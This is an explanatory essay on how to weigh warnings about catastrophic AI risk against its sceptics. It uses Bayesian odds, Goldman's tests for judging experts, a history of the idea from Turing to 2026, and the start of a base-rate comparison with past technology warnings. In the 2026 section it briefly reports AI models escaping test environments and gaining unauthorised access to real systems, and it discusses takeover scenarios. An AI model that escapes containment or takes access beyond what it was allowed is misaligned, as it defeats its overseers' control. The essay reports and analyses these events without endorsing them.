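# AI risk, its outsider origins and its sceptics: how to judge dissent by the same rules on both sides

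## What is being judged and by which tests

AI risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that reducing this risk deserves serious effort now. People who mostly worked outside the AI profession developed it in the 2000s. Heads of AI companies, a Nobel laureate and politicians on both sides of the Atlantic now voice versions of it. Sceptics think the concern is wrong, greatly exaggerated or premature.

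Its reception has changed quickly. On 30 March 2023 a reporter at the White House told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, had written that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". The American Presidency Project's transcript marks laughter at that point, and more when the reporter repeated the line. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reported that within days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action and Andy Burnham was speaking at Prime Minister's Questions of "risks to national security". At the end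 of the month President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Official language is still divided. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Earlier that month, Trump had called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX" in a post. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, treats the post as part of a wider campaign against AI safety advocates.

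Some people who reject the concern about AI risk have begun to describe themselves as the dissenters, shut out of the discussion or under pressure to keep quiet. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that the AI industry has set the terms of debate, and he wants the framing itself challenged. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said as he left the company that people there "would like me to not tell the world" that large language models are a dead end (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun's grievance was about research methods and Ball's is about who gets a hearing, so neither is quite claiming censorship by people worried about AI. But sceptics now attract the sort of label once applied to those people, as in Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026).

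### Four claims under one name

"AI risk" covers at least four claims, and they need separate verdicts:

- (a) Very capable AI is coming within decades.
- (b) Such systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend.
- (c) This could be catastrophic.
- (d) Catastrophe is nearly certain by default, meaning unless people change course.

Public argument blurs the distinction between (c) and (d) more often than any other. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, called that figure "not unreasonable", as Ball reports. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has given odds between one in five and one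 in three. These alarming estimates support claim (c), but Alexander's odds also contradict claim (d), because they imply that humanity will probably survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do hold (d), or something close to it, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Part of the apparent reversal comes from comparing positions on different claims. The sentence that people laughed at in 2023 was a statement of (d). The 2026 accord doesn't commit anyone to (d), and a company can accept audits and board oversight while thinking extinction is a remote possibility.

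Sceptics differ among themselves in the same way. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view, which is a flat denial of (c). His view that language models are a dead end bears on only one route to (a). The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic in print since 2018, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and criticises the latter.

The claims also call for different evidence. We can check (a) by waiting, because it has a rough date. Researchers can test (b), at least partly, on existing systems. Claims (c) and (d) concern an unprecedented event, and each adds premises to those of the claim before it. A writer who foresaw in 2005 that machines would soon become very capable deserves credit for (a), but only a fraction of that credit for (d).

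### Starting odds and the Galileo gambit

An outsider is someone who, at the date in question, lacks recognised standing in the field whose experts people consider competent to judge a claim. Most people who must judge an outsider's warning cannot work through the technical case themselves, so they fall back on a dissent heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging claims that experts reject or ignore.

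A sensible heuristic starts from a base rate: the share of similar past claims that turned out right. Evidence about the particular case then moves the estimate up or down. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and it is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 1 outsider in 20 turns out to be right (an invented figure), which makes the starting odds 1:19. Suppose also that some sign, such as careful replies to critics, is three times as common among outsiders who are right as among those who are wrong. The odds for an outsider who shows the sign are then 3:19, or 3 chances in 22, which is about 14%. The sign nearly triples the probability from 5%, but the outsider is still probably wrong. A second sign of the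 same strength, if it is independent of the first, raises the odds to 9:19, or about 32%. Reaching even odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of 19.

Starting from the base rate keeps us from giving a story even odds just because it is vivid. But the base rate cannot distinguish one outsider from another, and it depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases someone chose to count.

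Likelihood ratios show what is wrong with the Galileo gambit, the inference that a view is right, or probably right, because others ridicule or suppress it. Logically Fallacious' *Galileo Fallacy* also includes a milder version in its definition, that a mocked idea "should be given more credibility". People who argue this way cite Alfred Wegener on continental drift or Ignaz Semmelweis on antiseptics. Carl Sagan replied, in a remark that Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012) dates to 1979, that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Orac (2005), in *The Galileo Gambit*, made the same point with a line borrowed from the writer Michael Shermer, "heresy does not equal correctness". The list of heroes leaves out the people who were mocked and were wrong. Suppose critics mock 90% of the outsiders who are wrong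 and 90% of those who are right. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and mockery does not change the odds that an outsider is right. If critics mock only 60% of those who are right, the ratio is two thirds, and mockery lowers the outsider's chance of being right from 5% to about 3.4%.

Either way the effect is small, so a critic who treats laughter as a refutation makes much the same mistake as an outsider who treats it as a compliment. The laughter at the White House was almost no evidence about AI. On the sceptics' side, LeCun has likened attempts to restrict openly released AI models to the resistance of the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire to the printing press, a comparison that appears in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. This is not much evidence either, because the Church's misjudgement of printing has little bearing on whether open models are safe.

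### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson without time to become an expert could judge between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence that such a person might use: the arguments the rivals offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by those who certify expertise, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. The base rate is a sixth test, which sets the starting odds that evidence from the other five can then change.

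A layperson can rarely judge expert arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. But a layperson can observe how the argument goes. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign of who knows more. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both and be wrong. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. In his written reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about debates but called his public writing on AI "dishonorable". The letters are more useful to a lay reader than the debate would have been, because the reader can check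 which points each man answered and which he dropped, though not whether the answers are correct.

Agreement among experts looks like a matter of counting, and Goldman shows why it isn't. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. More exactly, if X already believes a hypothesis H, then Y's agreement adds evidence only when

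P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Y's agreement adds no evidence even if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether or not X is right, because the likelihood ratio is then 0.8 to 0.8, which is 1. Y's agreement does count if Y reached the view separately, or if Y heard X's reasons, tried objections that X had never considered, and found that the objections failed. A small group of people who think for themselves can therefore outweigh a large group who don't. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

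The condition matters for both camps. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That is a lot of agreement on (c), but how much it adds depends on how many of those researchers had examined the question rather than absorbed an answer from colleagues, which a headcount cannot show.

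Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in computer science is good evidence of competence in the field as it stands. It is weaker evidence on a question the field has hardly studied, and weaker still when the dispute is about whether the field has overlooked something. Credentials also cannot settle the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun about extinction, since both have about as many as anyone alive. Ball makes a related point, citing the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters assume that the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world. Building it does give people knowledge relevant to (a) and (b), but (c) also depends on politics, biology and military affairs,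 where an AI engineer may be a novice too.

Interests are among the easier things for a layperson to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A gap that wide is a reason to trust company-funded results less, though it doesn't show which of them are wrong. The test works best when only one side has something to gain, and in the dispute over AI both do. Elon Musk called the alarm over Coxon's resignation a "psy op", and Ough notes that Musk owns a frontier AI company. Johnston, who is sympathetic to AI safety, collected over 10,000 tweets from the backlash and traced much of it to accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a layperson who seeks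 a second opinion will then get the same bias again.

Track record may be the best of the five tests, in Goldman's view, but it is the one least often available to laypeople. It works because laypeople can later check some esoteric statements for themselves. Only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A forecaster who is repeatedly right on questions with many possible answers probably knows the subject.

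Forecasts of extinction fit this test badly, because nobody would be alive to confirm that a forecaster was right about (d). Forecasters can still be judged on the intermediate steps they predict. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote, has an AI kill almost everyone in mid-2030, after a series of earlier developments that readers can check as the dates pass. Getting those right would be good evidence of insight into (a) and perhaps (b).

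*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 philosophy paper, disputes that laypeople will reliably reach better justified judgments by assessing the experts instead of the issue. Goldman's conclusion was mixed, and he called the layperson's situation "often daunting". The tests are best treated as giving modest likelihood ratios. They are useful in combination when they are independent, but one test alone is seldom strong enough to move someone from 5% credence to confidence.

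### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Much of the argument over AI risk is about the people who believe in it. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, for example, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) recounts salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science in the rationalist community, the circle around Yudkowsky in which much of the early concern took shape. He argues that this history matters now that the community's alumni want public trust on AI. Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, makes a similar argument about funding, pointing out that the people who spread Coxon's warning share funders with the AI companies.

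Arguments of this kind offer a debunking explanation, which accounts for why people hold a belief and would work equally well if the belief were false. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to assume that a claim's origin settles whether it is true. But origin still matters to a layperson relying on testimony, for the reason Goldman gives about the guru's followers. If someone would have issued a warning whether or not it was true, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the layperson should give it no weight.

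Explaining away a piece of evidence removes only the weight it added. Suppose a debunking explanation fully accounts for the one sign that raised the outsider's chance of being right from 5% to 14%. The chance then returns to 5%, and lowering it further takes evidence against the claim itself. Likewise, proof that industry money paid for every sceptical post of September 2026 would remove those posts as evidence, but it would not make extinction any likelier. Duncan's history, if accurate, is a reason to give some witnesses less weight, but whether AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend depends on the systems themselves.

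## Establish who was an outsider, and when

Outsiders built the movement around AI risk, but several of its main ideas came from people at the centre of early computing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of those ideas while he was running the Singularity Institute. The timeline opens with an outsider, Samuel Butler, who was a sheep farmer in New Zealand in 1863 when he predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and proposed destroying all of them. Scientists appear in the timeline from the late 1940s.

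### Insiders, 1951 to 1988

Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, raised the subject of AI risk twice in 1951. In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if we could keep it subservient by switching off the power, we would feel "greatly humbled", which he called a "new danger". Elsewhere that year he said he expected such machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and to take control at some stage. He had little to back this up. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) points out that in 1950 he had admitted to having no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence. AI was also not yet a profession that he could be inside or outside of, since the name "artificial intelligence" dates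 from the mid-1950s.

Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science* in 1960. He was a professor of mathematics at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His main evidence was a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the man who had programmed it. He argued from this that a learning machine may reach its conclusions by steps its designer no longer follows, and may act too fast for anyone to notice a mistake in time. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games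 could pursue a win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

That is claim (b), unintended aims, and an early form of claim (c), catastrophe. But Wiener did not think very capable AI was close. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level "for a long time at least". He was eminent, but he belonged more to the neighbouring field of cybernetics than to the new field of AI. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later said he had done so partly to escape association with cybernetics.

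I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the mechanism that later writers relied on most. In 1959 he wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and that the outcome could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving people. His better-known paper of 1965 named this the "intelligence explosion". He held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. By 1970 he was explaining that switching off the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the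 problem and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. He was wrong, but his forecast was respectable in 1965, when Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. So claim (a), that very capable AI will arrive within decades, was then an insider's claim. It embarrassed AI researchers only after several such forecasts had failed.

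These men's eminence counts for less than it seems to, because nobody in 1965 had expertise in superhuman machines and all three gave the danger a few pages at most. Good's agreement with Turing is also not as independent as Goldman's test requires, because the two had talked about machine intelligence while working together at Bletchley Park. Wiener is the most credible of the three because he reasoned from how an existing program behaved.

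An insider could also accept the danger and still want to build intelligent machines. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that such machines "threaten our existence". He favoured building them anyway because he thought only a fast-growing culture could survive asteroids, plagues and other threats. Moravec therefore held a form of (c) but did not have AI risk concern, which also requires thinking that people should work to reduce the risk.

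### From a NASA symposium to DeepMind

The next influential statement came from outside the field, in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge was a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, and he wrote the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed human extinction as "one possibility". He also described what would count against his forecast. If single neurons computed far more than most people believed, hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress in chips would level off in the early 2000s. His view of hardware had some respectable support, since most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines thought machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty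 years.

Even so, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" in his book *Our Final Century*. Burden et al., who recall this, consider his scepticism perfectly reasonable because no formal framework or observations supported the predictions. Rees was worried about other technological catastrophes, and in 2012 he co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies AI among other threats to human survival.

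Much of the discussion meanwhile took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and attracted libertarian technology enthusiasts. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, but also Marvin Minsky, another of AI's founders. Their views differed. Finney (1998), a message to the list, quotes Hanson saying that he and Max More, a leading Extropian, both "took issue with Vinge's timing claim".

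Yudkowsky is the clearest case of an outsider. He left school after eighth grade because of ill health and taught himself computer science (*New York Times* profile, reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*). A journalist who interviewed him in 2008 found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing (Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). When he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he meant to build advanced AI himself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met him when Yudkowsky was a teenager, recalled that he seemed to think only he was clever enough to do it.

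In 2000, Yudkowsky's views differed from those he is now famous for. He believed (a), and he thought the first self-improving AI might gain nearly absolute physical power. But he also thought designers could make it "Friendly", his word for an AI that acts for humanity's benefit. The institute later turned from building AI to worrying about its safety, and Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. Nobody in 2000 could have dismissed claim (d), that catastrophe is nearly certain by default, as the Singularity Institute's founding dogma, because its founder did not yet hold it.

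Bostrom had far better credentials. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied AI and other large threats to humanity's future. An Oxford philosopher has recognised expertise on some of the questions, such as whether greater intelligence brings better values, but not on how soon engineers will build a thinking machine. From 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's part of it grew into a community site, *LessWrong*.

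Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was an early reader of both sites and a sympathetic observer. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame "many laugh off such discussion", but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he explained that most arguments he heard for focusing on existential risk sounded as if they would work equally well "regardless of almost any empirical facts". This is a fair complaint, since hearing such an argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it provides little evidence. Widespread ridicule of the subject tended to obscure positions like Karnofsky's, which took the topic seriously but doubted the people working on it.

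The Singularity Summit in that title was the institute's annual conference, funded by the investor Peter Thiel. There the outsiders met people who would soon be central to the field. According to LittleSis, a database of influential people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel through the conference, and the *Times* profile credits Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010. Hassabis then talked to Thiel about chess at a party at Thiel's house, an approach he had spent a year preparing. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, putting in about $2.25 million according to Business Insider.

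According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, when Google bought DeepMind for $400 million in 2014, the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. One of the founders, Shane Legg, had a doctorate in AI and had already described AI as his leading risk for the century. From about this point, some of the insiders who shared the concern had associated with the outsiders for years, so their agreement was not an independent judgement.

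### The field takes it up

Stuart Russell of Berkeley is the strongest example of an insider who cared about AI risk. He had co-written the standard AI textbook, and by 2013 he was speaking publicly about the long-term danger, on a panel at one of the field's main conferences. In April 2014 he published a warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed a few months later. Praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, neither of them an AI researcher, brought it attention. Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome of building superintelligence, which is closer to (d) than anything Russell had endorsed.

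Even Russell's standing depended on whom one asked. Deep learning, the training of large layered neural networks, had taken over the field after 2012, though neural networks had been unfashionable a few years earlier. Some deep learning practitioners dismissed him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", and the leading figures in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, played down the danger at the time. A layperson looking for "the experts" in 2014 would therefore have found a textbook author on one side and the people behind the newest results on the other.

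The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, brought both groups to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published an open letter afterwards. Thousands signed, including Bostrom, Hassabis and LeCun. They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, arguing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signers agreed that (b) deserved research, but the letter contains no forecast and does not mention extinction. LeCun could therefore sign it without accepting (c), which he has continued to reject.

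That research soon became part of ordinary computer science. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and an industry body, the Partnership on AI, all in 2016. *Concrete Problems* treated the danger as accidents in machine-learning systems, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. Researchers could work on such problems without having an opinion on superintelligence.

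Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. He has since called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. Some of the people Yudkowsky had persuaded of the danger, at least partly, were now building the technology he feared. In 2022 he announced that humanity was not going to solve the problem.

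On 30 March 2023, reporters at the White House were still laughing at the idea of AI risk. In May, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, saying he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports Hinton's odds of an AI-driven catastrophe as 10% to 20%. Bengio publicly changed his mind in the same months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

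Those signers, who did not include LeCun, explicitly accepted (c), which nobody had to do in 2015. They gave no probability or date. They also named no mechanism, so someone who feared only that terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen could honestly sign.

Governments followed in November, when Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models had potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They mentioned problems of control and of alignment with human intent, meaning whether a system does what people want. They thus recognised (b) and (c) as possibilities, but they did not say how likely either was and took on no binding limits.

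### What people conceded in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg writes that the letter came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. PBS adds that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Someone could ask for the means to slow down while thinking the danger is fairly modest. But the request goes further than the 2015 letter, whose signers asked for more research and not for slower development.

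Jacob Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post that Fortune (2026) credited with over 150 million views, he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his claim that executives soften their language for the press and express fear in private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quoted his prediction of superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. His complaint about the companies was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate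 to the pressure it operates under, but not fake.

Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, confirmed it. Whether those colleagues are right is a separate question, on which a pretraining researcher has real standing for (a) but not much more than other people for (c). Hubinger said that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This is probably the most informative admission of the episode, because he leads the group whose job is to find one. He is an insider with an outsider's background, since he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic.

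The size of a warning's audience is not evidence that the warning is true. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and with Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's resignation reached about a million. By September the public had turned against data centres, with 64% of respondents in one survey opposed to building them rapidly, and politicians had a reason to listen. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, whether it is true or false.

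The concessions in the official texts of that autumn vary widely in extent. Signing the White House accord did not commit anyone to any of the four claims. A company might want the accord's controls and audits because it feared hackers or lawsuits, and Trump could sign without retracting his "hoax" post.

In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, went much further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Those are claims (b) and (c), reached through the mechanism that Good named in 1965. An essay in a party journal indicates which opinions are permitted, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global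 framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. People who reject all four claims could still support such a framework because they worry about fraud or autonomous weapons.

### Standing by claim and year

The table shows which claims each person or group had endorsed at each date. "Not stated" means that someone could sign or write the text without taking a view on that claim.

| Date | Who, with standing in AI at the time | (a) Within decades | (b) Unintended aims | (c) Could be catastrophic | (d) Nearly certain |
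|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing, insider before the field had a name | Not stated | Not stated | Machines take control | No |
| 1960 | Wiener, eminent in a neighbouring field | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1959–1970 | Good, insider | Yes, before 2000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1988 | Moravec, insider | Yes | Not stated | Yes | No |
| 1993 | Vinge, outsider with a university post | Yes, by 2030 | Yes | Yes | No |
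| 2000 | Yudkowsky, outsider with no degree | Yes | Yes, but solvable | Yes | No |
| 2014 | Bostrom, outsider with an Oxford post | Left open | Yes | Yes | A plausible default |
| 2014 | Russell, insider | Left open | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2015 | Signers of the open letter, many of them insiders | Not stated | Worth research | Not stated | Not stated |
| May 2023 | Signers of the extinction statement, many of them insiders | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
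| Nov 2023 | Governments at Bletchley | Not stated | Possible | Yes | Not stated |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, influential but without academic standing in AI | No date given | Yes | Yes | Yes, with current methods |
| Sept 2026 | Hubinger, insider | Yes | Yes | Yes, above 10% | No |
| Sept 2026 | Signers of the White House accord | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Claim (c) had at least one well-qualified supporter in most decades from the 1950s on, though such supporters were few and rarely pursued it. Dismissing it in 2005 as a belief held only by amateurs would have been a factual mistake, but hardly any working AI researcher was then treating it as a problem to solve, and the people who were had little standing in the field. Claim (a) went from insiders to outsiders and back again. The standing of claim (d) has changed least. Some people inside the companies may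 hold it privately, but no government or company has endorsed it, and its best-known advocates are still Yudkowsky and Soares. The low starting odds that suit an outsider's claim therefore apply almost fully to (d) today, and much less to (c) since Russell took it up.

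## Choose a base rate from earlier technological warnings

An outsider's warning should start with low odds, but how low depends on which past warnings we count. Someone who thinks first of asbestos will expect ignored warnings to come true, while someone who thinks first of the fear that a particle collider would swallow the Earth will expect them to prove false. We can avoid this bias by writing down a rule for which warnings to include before looking at how any of them turned out, and then keeping every case that meets it.

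A rule suited to AI risk includes a warning if it concerns large harm from a technology, comes mainly from people outside the responsible field, and comes before anyone has established the harm. The responsible field is the one whose specialists a government or newspaper would have consulted at the time. The timing condition excludes campaigners who joined after the science had settled, because their record is bound to be good.

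Each warning then gets one of four outcomes. It is borne out if the harm came, or if researchers measured it coming. It is false if the predicted date or conditions arrived without the harm. It is averted if people acted and there is good evidence that the harm would otherwise have come. All other warnings are undecided, including those about machines that nobody has built.

### Eight famous cases

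Asbestos is the best case for the outsiders. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and "glass-like" under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, call Deane and her colleagues "laywomen" whose reports nobody refuted or acted on. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. A government inquiry heard about the man in 1906, did not check his story, and left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In 1930 a government study found lung scarring in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more. Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, and Gee and Greenberg put the likely deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years at 250,000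 to 400,000. Deane had no medical standing, but factory safety was her job, and she reported only that the dust was harmful, without forecasting harm on that scale.

The people who warned about leaded petrol were insiders. Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service in 1922 that it would be a "serious menace to the public health". Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. General Motors' chief chemist had replied to such worries that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but admitted that the company had no experimental data. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that Henderson lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil soon after he criticised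 industry-funded research. The United States began to phase the fuel out in the 1970s. The Independent describes a later campaigner, active from the late 1960s, whose colleagues marginalised him before events proved him right. He was also a scientist, so his case shows that experts can treat a colleague as an outsider when he isn't one.

Leo Szilárd is another example. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilárd saw that a chain reaction could make a bomb. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter alerting President Roosevelt to that possibility. But Szilárd had a doctorate in physics and had worked with Einstein, so a layperson in 1933 would have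 seen one physicist disagreeing with a more eminent one.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Both were university chemists but new to the chemistry of the stratosphere. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported their ozone measurements in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out the gases, followed in 1987.

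The warning about the millennium bug, or Y2K, also came from insiders. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and other programmers pointed out that computers would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with only minor faults.

The "grey goo" warning is closer to AI risk. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* molecular machines that could copy themselves and, if they escaped control, consume the living world. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize in chemistry, later argued that nobody could build such machines. Drexler came to play the scenario down, saying that useful nanotechnology did not need free-living replicators. Nobody has built such a replicator, so the warning has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

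The fear of collider black holes came from outsiders and was false. In 2008 Walter Wagner, who had studied some physics and worked in nuclear medicine, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, saying it might create a black hole that would consume the planet. Physicists replied in detail, and the collider has been smashing protons together since 2009.

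Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had specialised in butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich was an outsider in agriculture, but the rule excludes him because his warning was about population growth, not a technology. Leaving him out makes the outsiders' record look better, so someone who wrote the rule after looking at the cases could be accused of choosing it to get that result.

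| Warning | Date | Main warners | Outside the field? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
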